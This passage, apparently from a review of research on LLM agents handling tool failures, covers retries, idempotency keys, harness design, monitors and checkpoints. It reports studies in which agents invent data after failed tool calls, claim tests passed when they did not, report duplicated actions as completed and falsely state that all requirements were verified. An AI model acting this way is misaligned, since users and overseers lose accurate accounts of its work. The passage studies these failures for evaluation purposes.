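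Kraishan suggests that the difference lies in the task, because a model in the calculator experiment has one result to consider, while an agent has to notice an anomaly in the middle of a plan. That may be part of the explanation, but ToolMaze tasks take five or more calls and a warning helped there too. The warning raised every model's overall score, which combines task success, recovery and efficiency, by between 1 and 21 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 8% of temporary quiet faults without the warning and 55% with it.

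A second experiment in *Tools Fail* also counts against this explanation. Two models that can interpret images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the output of software controlling a simulated household robot. They had to accept or reject one result at a time, such as a list of detected objects or a suggested movement, so they had no multi-step plan to follow. The simple warning made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed errors and false alarms, GPT-4o's score for judging suggested movements fell from 43 to 42 and Gemini's rose from 49 to 55. A checklist of common mistakes raised Gemini's score to 63, perhaps because it specified what to look for.

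How easily a model can check the result once it has been warned seems to matter more. It can redo a sum, for example. ToolMaze used a language model to write its quiet faults, with instructions to make them obvious and detectable by common sense. They included negative prices, a count of ten beside an empty list, and a completed payment without a transaction number. By contrast, a number that Kraishan's software changed by 20% might still be plausible, and sometimes the history may have held nothing that contradicted it, in which case a warning could not have helped the agent find evidence of the error.

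In the calculator tests, noticing a fault also depended on what the model could check. In a version where models only had to accept or reject an answer, they caught far fewer mistakes when the correct answer was above a million. They also responded more to the number of changed characters than to the size of the numerical error. The larger models could still reject most wrong answers to problems they had failed to solve themselves, so noticing that a result is wrong can be easier than producing the right one.

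The warnings also differed in content. Zhu and colleagues told agents to check that results made sense and to stop if a step was impossible, and added that other combinations of tools might work. This advice covers how to respond to a fault as well as how to notice one. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under temporary loud faults from 49% to 75.5%, although an agent can hardly overlook an explicit error message. Kraishan had already told agents in the standard instructions to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra line may have added little. No experiment here varied the wording and the difficulty of the check separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

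Warnings can also do harm. When the smaller models in *Tools Fail* received one, they began to reject many correct results. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would see an improvement, even though an agent that rejects too many correct results isn't much use.

### From noticing to a correct answer

Zhang and colleagues used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and followed them from noticing a fault to the final answer. They started with recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or summarising a live shopping broadcast. They cut each recording off just after an important intermediate value and made three versions, with the correct value, a plausible wrong one, or an explicit failure. Each of ten models then continued from there. This gave 167 matched sets. Every model therefore met the same fault after the same history. The models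 could usually get reliable data by calling the original tool again.

| Model | Noticed the wrong value | Success with correct value | Success with wrong value | Success with explicit failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 71.6% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Range for all ten | 20.8–33.6% | 71.6–82.7% | 27.7–40.3% | 50.7–56.4% |

A wrong value roughly halved the success rate, and every model did better when the failure was explicit. Success meant that another language model judged the final answer correct, so an agent that passed on a wrong value couldn't score well just because the database was intact. These detection rates aren't comparable with Kraishan's, because here an agent counted as noticing only if it identified the anomaly and acted on it.

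Noticing a wrong value was often not enough to recover from it. Models that noticed succeeded in 65.5% of runs when they called the original tool again, and in 38.7% when they didn't. Models made such calls in only 147 of roughly 1,570 runs with a wrong value, and 87 of the calls returned the original correct value. Some models then failed to use the good evidence they had. One agent worked out the correct timestamps for the opening of a broadcast, then changed its definition of the opening and picked the wrong comment.

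Agents didn't always do better on the faults they noticed more often. They noticed 34% of wrong numbers but succeeded in only 22% of those runs. When a similar product or person had replaced the right one, they noticed 26% of the time and succeeded 51% of the time. They also noticed faults near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, yet the early faults led to more failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early fault is easier to see because there is less history around it, but can do more damage because more steps follow it.

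They also tried to make agents notice more faults. Before using any tool result, the model had to take an extra step to consider whether it was trustworthy. This demands more than Kraishan's single line in the instructions, and it had a clearer effect. All three models tested noticed more wrong values and called the original tool again more often. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeat calls. Success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors without completing any more tasks.

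## Retrying, correcting, stopping or inventing an answer

An agent that detects a fault can repeat the call, change it, try another approach, or stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by what the agent should do next.

| Error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A data service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
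| Correctable | An edit fails because the text to be replaced is empty | Call again with a corrected value |
| Beyond the agent's control | A data service demands an access token that the agent doesn't have | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

Repeating a call helps only if the fault has cleared by then, so the agent also needs a limit on repeats. Changing the arguments works only if the model receives a message that identifies the defect. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the Model Context Protocol, reclassifies invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool errors so that the message reaches the model. An agent should stop only if it has no other way to complete the task, such as using a second copy of the data. When a file is missing, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* recommends listing the folder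 to find the right name. When a result is damaged, it recommends repeating the call once before treating the data as unavailable.

### When a repeat is safe

Repeating an idempotent call, such as one that sets the flight date to Thursday, has no further effect. Under a draft internet standard from the IETF, web requests that read, replace or delete a resource are idempotent, but POST requests, which programs often use to create something new, are not. Repeating a POST request after a timeout can therefore create a duplicate.

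A caller can easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by sending requests until one is confirmed. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), notes that performing it exactly once is harder. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. If the service has already completed a request with that key, it returns the original response without performing the action again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a payment library that retries automatically with such a key. The library waits longer after each failure and varies the waits at random so that thousands of callers don't all retry at once. For a card charge without this protection, AWS advises making at most one attempt, with retries disabled.

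*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions. It tested nine models on simulated services such as payments, email and software deployment, with instructions to perform each action exactly once, and recorded every action that took effect. When a write succeeded but its reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before repeating the call. The same models duplicated the write in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress and took effect later.

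Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. When a call times out, the agent may not be able to tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must resend it at some point, say within five minutes. If the original request takes effect after ten minutes, every check in the first five will give the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent will resend it, and both requests will take effect. Agent B in the flight example avoids double bookings because it never repeats an update, but it also leaves lost updates undone.

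An agent that knows the longest possible delay can avoid the dilemma by waiting. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking achieved exactly-once results in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. With idempotency keys on every write and code that attached them, the figures were 94% and 1.5 minutes. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it when they retried. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something, so their users would have had little reason to look for a second charge.

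A retry can also turn out well without having been justified. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for telling the two apart:

```
AdmitRetry(a; o, c) =
    ProtectedReplay(a, c)
    or, for every w in W(o, c):  Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)
```

Here *a* is the proposed retry, *o* is what the agent has observed, and *c* is what the tool guarantees. *W(o, c)* is the set of situations consistent with both *o* and *c*. A retry is justified if a valid key makes it harmless, or if the original call has ended without any effect in every situation in *W(o, c)*.

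Suppose a call times out and the agent checks for its result and finds nothing, but the check may be out of date. The original call may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. Retrying without an idempotency key works in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two. A grader who tested only the first case would give full marks to an agent that took an unjustified risk by retrying.

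### The same error text can lead to different actions

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way an error reaches a model changes its next action. Their main comparison used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tools were read-only, so repeating a call was always safe. Each model gave the same output for the same input, so differences between conditions did not come from chance variation in its output.

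They delivered each failure in five ways:

- the failed call and its error stay in the conversation, with nothing added
- both stay, and a sentence of advice follows the error in the tool result
- both disappear, and a note with the advice follows the user's original request
- both stay, and the note with the advice appears in a new user message
- both disappear, and the note with the advice appears in a new user message

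The note repeats the failed call, its arguments and the error text. The advice gives the type of error and how to respond, for example that retrying should succeed. Conditions with advice therefore measure whether a model follows instructions about errors, not whether it would have diagnosed them unaided.

An earlier experiment with eight models also included a note without advice, which replaced the failed call and its result. These are the percentages of correct next actions for two of the models, with each percentage based on 60 conversations.

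| Model and error | Tool result only | Tool result with advice | Note only | Note with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, correctable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, beyond its control | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correctable | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beyond its control | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

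Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary error when given the ordinary tool result, but always did when a note restated the error. Its perfect score for stopping in the first column is therefore poor evidence that it recognised when a retry would not help, since it also stopped when it should have retried. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, called the tool again after nearly every error. A test with only temporary errors would favour Llama, and one with only refusals would favour Qwen.

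Llama's failure to stop depended on the layout of the conversation. With the sentence "Do not call any tool again" added, the model still made a call in all 60 conversations. When the failed exchange stayed in place and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with an ordinary tool result. It stopped in 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, and in 100% when the exchange stayed and the same note came in a new user message.

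How an agent recovers from an error therefore depends on its software as well as its model. Two agents that run on the same model and receive the same error can act differently because their software arranges the conversation differently. A claim such as "this model stops when access is refused" needs to include how the refusal reached the model.

No arrangement was best for every model. Keeping the exchange and adding a new message beat replacing the exchange with a note by an average of 3.9 points in the seven smaller models and 5.3 points in the six larger ones, but the advantage disappears without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Even Llama-3.1-8B handled temporary errors worse when the exchange was kept, repeating the call after 82% of them, compared with 100% when the note replaced the exchange.

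Keeping a failed call in the context can also make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54 in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, whatever message followed it. In the larger models that Woo and colleagues scored, the record usually made the failed call less likely, but it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases.

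Sensitivity to wording isn't limited to small open-weight models. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out call with a valid idempotency key and a second, invalid key. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", although the tool's guarantees were identical. In 11 of the remaining 30 cases the model retried with the invalid key, and in the other 19 it left the task unresolved. Because "recovery key" is a misleading hint, the result is stronger evidence that the model is suggestible than that it responds to trivial changes. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

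### From a better next action to a finished task

Woo and colleagues then took the version that keeps the failed exchange and built it into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and assembles its input text. The engine had to recognise each error from flags and wording, without access to a record of which fault the testers had injected.

On ToolMaze's explicit errors, the pass rate rose by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary faults, where their pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%, while on permanent faults it rose only from 48.3% to 51.0%. In this version of the scoring, a model passed on a permanent fault if it reached the broken tool and then called no other tool, so a pass shows only that it stopped.

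The engine attached the right advice to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and no advice to most of the rest. A harness that was given the exact kind of each fault scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the engine in the two groups, even though it put its advice in the tool result, which had generally worked less well in the earlier experiments. Better information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the advice is placed, but the comparison changed both at once.

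The same engine produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's 24 Loud/Quiet tasks. The score for reaching the right final state changed by −1.1 points in the smaller models and +0.5 in the larger ones. Woo and colleagues point out that the engine corrects one step, while the score depends on the whole task. The engine also gave no advice about a missing tool, the only fault that clearly reduced recovery in Kraishan's experiment, so it may have had little left to improve.

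Another test paired the engine with a programming agent called Qwen Code, which had to fetch data, write a result file and run tests. In one condition, the data service always refused access, so any result file had to contain invented data. With the intervention, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. Without it, the agent wrote a file in 5 of 12 runs. It appeared to report the problem in 7 runs, but in one of those it claimed that the tests had passed, and in two others it described the error accurately but left an invented file in place. Six tasks and two models are enough to show that the behaviour occurs, but too few to show how common it is.

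### What leads agents to invent answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measures this behaviour on a larger scale. Its 30 tasks use real files with real access permissions, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task has a known answer and a second route to it. The experiment injected nine kinds of fault into runs by four agents, for a total of 2,100 runs. (In 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.)

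Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values. It counted as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that it couldn't get the data.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
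| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Fabrication also varied with the kind of fault. When a tool returned incomplete or altered data that looked normal, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused access to a file, only 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in honest failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* concludes that the fault has more influence than the model, because it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication. But fault and model together explain only about a tenth of that variation. The finding that the fault matters more also depends heavily on the cases with incomplete or altered data. Under the other eight faults, fabrication ranged only from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower spread than the one between the four agents.

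A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the bad result affects how often agents fabricate. It broke the same call in the same task in three ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

The proposed explanation is "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. The alternative is that agents retry repeatedly and then invent something under pressure. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs with a lasting fault, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a truncated result isn't a visible failure, so runs with one count in the second group whatever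 the agent does. But after incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs, which rules out repeated retrying as the main cause in those cases.

Some of these answers are fabrications only in a loose sense. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because a truncated read had returned only half of the rows. Its sum was correct for the data it had. If the run contained a sign that rows were missing, such as a row count, the agent ignored counterevidence. Otherwise, the mistake was avoidable only in the sense that the agent could have looked for such a sign.

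Two changes to the instructions support this distinction between noticing and honesty. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but left it at about 40% for incomplete data, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and left the rate of correct answers unchanged. This is stronger evidence for the value of deliberation than Kraishan's comparison of reasoning and instruct models, because it compares the same models with and without written reasoning.

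The experiment also shows that whether a fault is beyond an agent's control depends on what the agent is allowed to do. DeepSeek-V4 gave the correct answer in 9.7% of runs with a locked file, but in 81.9% when the harness let it change the file's permissions. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether unlocking the file counts as recovery, since its owner may have locked it on purpose.

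### A monitor that checks the answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also tests a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and checks its answer. It combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. It works as follows:

1. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews the run after every step. Code counts identical repeats and consecutive errors, and the model can send the agent an instruction, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. It can do this up to five times per run.
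2. When the agent submits an answer, code extracts the main values. If it finds none, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
4. Otherwise, code rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool result.
5. The model checks whether the remaining answers address the question that the user asked.

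After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and resubmit it once, so a correct run can still succeed after a mistaken rejection. An early version of the check asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the last check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so code can do much of the final checking. Some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model giving advice during the run. The benefit also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of correct answers roughly doubled, from 19% to 39%, while Claude Haiku's fell by 5.7 percentage points and its fabrication rate fell by 6.9. Whether Claude Haiku's result is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than a missing one.

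The monitor helps least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates only after an error, and truncated data produces no error, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. Even if it had acted, it would have accepted the $32,000 total, because recalculating the sum from the same half of the rows gives the same result. The check for unsupported values rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool result, so an answer with one real value can pass even if its other values are invented. The recalculation also sometimes rejected correct answers because it misinterpreted tasks that asked for a converted total.

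### The same calls with a different last message

Suppose two agents have to add up a year's sales. Both try to read the sales file and receive "permission denied", and both list the folder and find no other copy. One then tells the user, "I couldn't open the sales file, so I can't give you a total." The other writes, "Total sales were $48,200." Both made the same calls with the same arguments, got the same results and left every file in the same state, so neither a log of tool calls nor the final files would show the difference. A grader who marks answers only as right or wrong would also miss it, because neither agent gave the correct total.

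The same thing can happen after a quiet fault. Two agents read the truncated file and add up the rows they receive. One reports $32,000 as the total for the year. The other notices that the rows end in June, so it reports $32,000 for the first half of the year and no figure for the second. It noticed the gap without making an extra call, so only the wording of its answer shows that it did.

A three-way score distinguishes between agents with similar pass rates. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs, but fabrications made up about a sixth of DeepSeek's failures and about half of Claude Haiku's.

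## Whether the model or the harness handles the error

The model, the harness, or both in turn can respond to a fault. The model usually chooses what to try next, but harness code determines whether a stalled command ends, whether the error reaches the model, and whether the run lasts long enough for another attempt.

### What each part of the harness does to a failed call

| Part of the harness | What it does | What can happen without it |
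|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Ends a call that has run too long and tells the model | The run waits and the model receives nothing |
| Returned error | Gives the failure to the model as a tool result | The failure crashes the run or stays hidden |
| Check after an edit | Tests the edited file and adds any problems to the tool result | A broken file looks like a successful edit |
| Retry or step limit | Caps the number of attempts or steps | The agent keeps trying until its time or money runs out |
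| Loop detector | Counts identical calls, then warns the model or ends the run | The agent repeats a call that can't work |
| Continuation prompt | Tells a model that has stopped early to carry on | The run ends with the work unfinished |
| Completion check | Tests the work when the model says that it has finished | A false claim ends the run |
| Checkpoint | Saves the current state so that the agent can return to it | The agent has to repair any damage step by step |

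*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with several of these parts. It returns every tool error to the model, so a failed action never crashes the loop. After the agent edits a Python file, the harness runs a quick check and adds any syntax errors or undefined names to the tool result. Without this check, the model would get no error when an edit saved correctly but broke the program. A loop detector sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical calls that all fail. Fan and colleagues kept these parts the same in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much each one helps.

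They did vary how the harness handles a long history. With a limit of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), an average of 78.7% of runs on one programming benchmark overflowed and ended early. Trimming the history prevented every overflow. One trimming method replaced old tool results with short stubs, which could in principle remove the counterevidence an agent needs to catch an earlier quiet fault. In some versions, the model could ask for the original text back, but in 36 of 64 experimental settings no model did. Being able to recover the text did not improve accuracy, so the missing details seldom seem to have mattered on these tasks.

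Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, measured the effect of completion checks. Their harness is for small models that run on a personal computer. These models often report success when the requested file doesn't exist. When a model reports that it has finished, the harness tests the files in the working folder and rejects the report if a test fails. Switching off five of the harness's six completion-time interventions lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap, so enforcing the rule in the harness worked better for these models than giving it as advice.

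A harness can also make a fault harder to see. In Wang and Huang's comparison of four harnesses, one system recorded eight lost connections to the model as completed runs, even though the failures had produced obvious errors.

### The same models in different harnesses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Five models each ran in four harnesses on three benchmarks, which makes 60 combinations. The other six paired Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra with the harnesses that their own developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, supply. These are the two models' results on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

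| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.94 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.70 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.46 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.16 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands comes from five tasks, each counted only once, so it could easily be due to chance. The 38-point change in the gap between OpenHands and PI is much less likely to be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 12 points if the runs were independent. The evidence that the harness affects the two models differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands.

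Part of the explanation may be that models differ in which jobs they do for themselves. PI is a small harness whose four tools read, write and edit files and run commands. It sets no time limit on commands by default, but GPT-6 Astra set one itself for 56–67% of the commands it ran there. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made more malformed tool calls and scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. openJiuwen limits how long a command can run and has separate tools for writing and editing files. A model that sets its own time limits loses little when the harness has none, but another model may depend on the harness to set them.

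### One frozen command in two harnesses

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both harnesses, it wrote a script for the image editor GIMP and ran it from the command line. The script didn't end with an instruction to quit, so GIMP finished the commands and then waited indefinitely for more.

In PI, this was the model's first attempt to use GIMP, after three setup commands. Neither the model nor the harness had set a time limit, so the call never returned. The model received no error and had no further turn. The run ended at the task's 40-minute deadline without an output file and scored 0.

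In openJiuwen, the first two attempts to use GIMP crashed, and the harness returned both errors to the model. The model moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt lacked the same instruction and froze in the same way, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that "the script doesn't call gimp-quit". It found that GIMP had written the image before freezing, and checked the size, the background colour and the position of the text. When it declared the task complete, the harness prompted it to check the requirements again, and this check also passed. The run took 11 minutes and scored 1.

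The openJiuwen run needed both the harness's timeout and the model's diagnosis to recover from the frozen command. The PI run doesn't show that Kimi can't recover from a frozen command, because the model received no indication that its command had frozen. The openJiuwen run was also partly lucky, since the output file already existed when the command timed out. The two runs also had different histories, because only the openJiuwen run had two crashes before the freeze that the model could learn from.

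The same thing happened in 34 PI runs across two benchmarks, each ending in a command that never returned. Another harness rule, in OpenHands, stops an agent after repeated identical failing actions. It ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had finished designing a repair but sent the malformed request four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Stopping repeated failures saves money when an agent is truly stuck, but here it may also have ended runs that a clearer error message could have rescued.

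Continuing cut-off replies also made a difference. When a model's reply reaches its maximum length before the model has finished, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

### Who starts a step

Li and colleagues examined how agents respond to errors they receive, using ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. The runs contained 192 failure signals that called for a response, and in 180 cases the model started the response without a prompt from the harness. The most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a specific repair. Models did this in 133 cases and resolved the problem in 116 of them. They changed strategy 16 times, always successfully, and repeated themselves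 11 times, 7 of them in one run.

In successful runs, agents responded to 81% of the signals with a diagnosis or repair, compared with 56% in unsuccessful runs. They also repeated themselves less often, in 1% of cases compared with 11%. This doesn't prove that repairs caused the success, because the failed runs may have involved harder problems.

The count of 180 out of 192 also understates what the harness does. It includes only failures that produced a signal, so it omits commands that freeze without a timeout. A harness that silently retried every failed call would also reduce the number of signals that reach the model. Still, the count shows that in these two harnesses, models did most of the repair work after receiving a failure signal.

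Li and colleagues propose labelling each important step in a trajectory by who started it:

- **The model on its own.** For example, it reads an error and corrects its command. This is the best evidence of what the model has learned to do.
- **The model after a message from the harness.** For example, it resumes work after a continuation prompt. The step may depend on that prompt, and it may even be one that the model had declined to take, as when GPT-6 Astra solved a CAPTCHA it had first left to the user.
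- **The harness on the model's behalf.** For example, a loop detector ends the run. This is evidence about the whole agent but says little about what the model would have done with another turn.

The labels record whether the model or the harness took each step, but they can't show everything the step depended on. In the GIMP run, the diagnosis counts as the model's, although the model could not have made it without the harness's timeout. To measure that dependence, a tester has to change the harness and run the task again.

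A prompt from the harness doesn't necessarily improve the result either. openJiuwen's prompt to check every requirement appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench runs, but it didn't decide the outcome in any matched pair that Li and colleagues read. Of Kimi's 45 failed tasks in openJiuwen, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 reports claimed that every requirement had been verified.

One of these tasks was to build a simulated games console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. Kimi made several real repairs, then compared frame 40 of the console's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console. The mismatch fell to zero, and Kimi treated this as proof of success. When the harness prompted it to check again, Kimi used the same faulty comparison for seven more turns and reported success again. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The harness's prompt gave Kimi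 no new evidence, whereas Wang and Huang's completion checks could return the result of a test that the model had not designed.

The study has other weaknesses as a comparison of harness parts. It counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs. The harnesses differed in their tools, limits and handling of long histories, so the differences in their scores can't be traced to any one part. The explanations in the case studies rest on a small number of matched pairs. Errors in the connection to the model's provider cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench, and the study counted those runs as failures. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from a general framework, while the other harnesses came as finished products.

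### A planner that makes no model calls

Adding or removing one part of a harness at a time (ablation) can separate effects that a comparison of whole harnesses mixes together. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, did this for agents playing a version of Battleship. The agent has 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an eight-by-eight grid, and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. The observations have a noise level of 0.1, so roughly one in ten is wrong. A wrong observation looks just like a right one, so the agent regularly has to handle errors that produce no error message.

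The simplest version of the harness is an ordinary program that makes no model calls. It keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships, updates them after every observation, and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. It doesn't need to identify which observation was wrong, because one false report only shifts the probabilities. Jung and Son then added three layers:

1. **Planning.** The program simulates each possible shot or question and chooses the one that it expects to narrow down the arrangements most.
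2. **Reflection.** The program tracks how well its predictions match events. If its confidence stays low and a simulation suggests that a change would help, it applies one of several programmed corrections.
3. **Model revision.** The trigger is similar, but a small language model may choose the correction.

For comparison, other agents called a language model on every turn and had none of these layers. Each version played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

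| Agent | Turns with a model call | Games won | 95% interval | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0% | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% | 0 |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% | 11.9 |
| With reflection | 0% | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% | 8.0 |
| With model revision | 4.3% | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% | 12.4 |

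Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without any model calls. The reported intervals before and after this change overlap slightly, between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son state that they don't. The improvement is probably still real, since it is about 2.6 times its standard error.

The fall in win rate after the reflection layer was added is harder to interpret, because that layer came with a different rule for asking questions. The win rate was already down to 57.4% with reflection installed but switched off, and switching it on lost only one more game out of 54. Reflection seems to have helped on some boards and hurt on others. In one game, the program made three corrections and won, while without them it used all 40 shots and lost. On other boards, a brief dip in confidence triggered an unnecessary correction that moved the agent's shots away from a good target.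 With three games per board, some of this variation could be chance.

GPT-5 mini won 42 games and the planner won 40. With a difference this small, the model could still be about 20 points better or 12 points worse, so the result doesn't show that the two agents are equally good. Even if many more games gave identical win rates, the agents would meet only the least strict of the four grades of sameness. Their trajectories already differ, since GPT-5 mini asked more questions per game.

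The agents would also need different repairs if the game changed, for example by giving false answers half the time. If the planner's code assumed a fixed noise level, the planner would keep giving the answers too much weight until a programmer corrected it. GPT-5 mini might detect the contradictions and stop asking questions. Jung and Son didn't test this, and the win rates provide no evidence about it.

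The game also suits a programmed planner unusually well, because its rules are known and a program can simulate the possible arrangements. A travel agent that meets an unfamiliar error message has no such list of possibilities. The language model in the final layer was also small, so a stronger one might have contributed more. The experiment shows that a harness can account for most of an agent's performance on one well-defined task, and that an evaluator can measure this by removing the model.

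### Adding recovery to a fixed model

An evaluator can also add a way to recover from errors without changing the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the conversation and the agent's workspace files each time the model makes a decision. If the model judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

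The tests of rewinding used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of requirements. When the agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed. If it failed the same requirement in five submissions in a row, the run ended. With GPT-5.4 in one harness, rewinding raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In two other harnesses, rewinding added 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points.

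In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue of images without changing six deliberately damaged test files. A wrong setting in the catalogue program overwrote those files. An agent that carried on after the mistake made new damaged files but didn't recover the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs to the library, and 26 restarts didn't produce a complete solution. AgentRewind returned the agent to the point just before the mistake, which restored the files and kept the repairs, and the agent then finished the task.

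A further experiment gives better evidence about recovery itself. Zhuang and colleagues collected 50 runs that had ended after repeated failures and copied each one's conversation and files. They continued every copy twice, once with an agent that could only carry on and once with an agent that could rewind. Both agents received the same message, which noted the failure and asked for a different approach. Agents that could only carry on completed 8% of the tasks, and those that could rewind completed 30%. Because both started from the same state, their earlier histories can't explain the difference.

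Removing parts of the system showed that an incomplete rewind can be worse than none:

| What the harness restored | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent carried on) | 62.2% |
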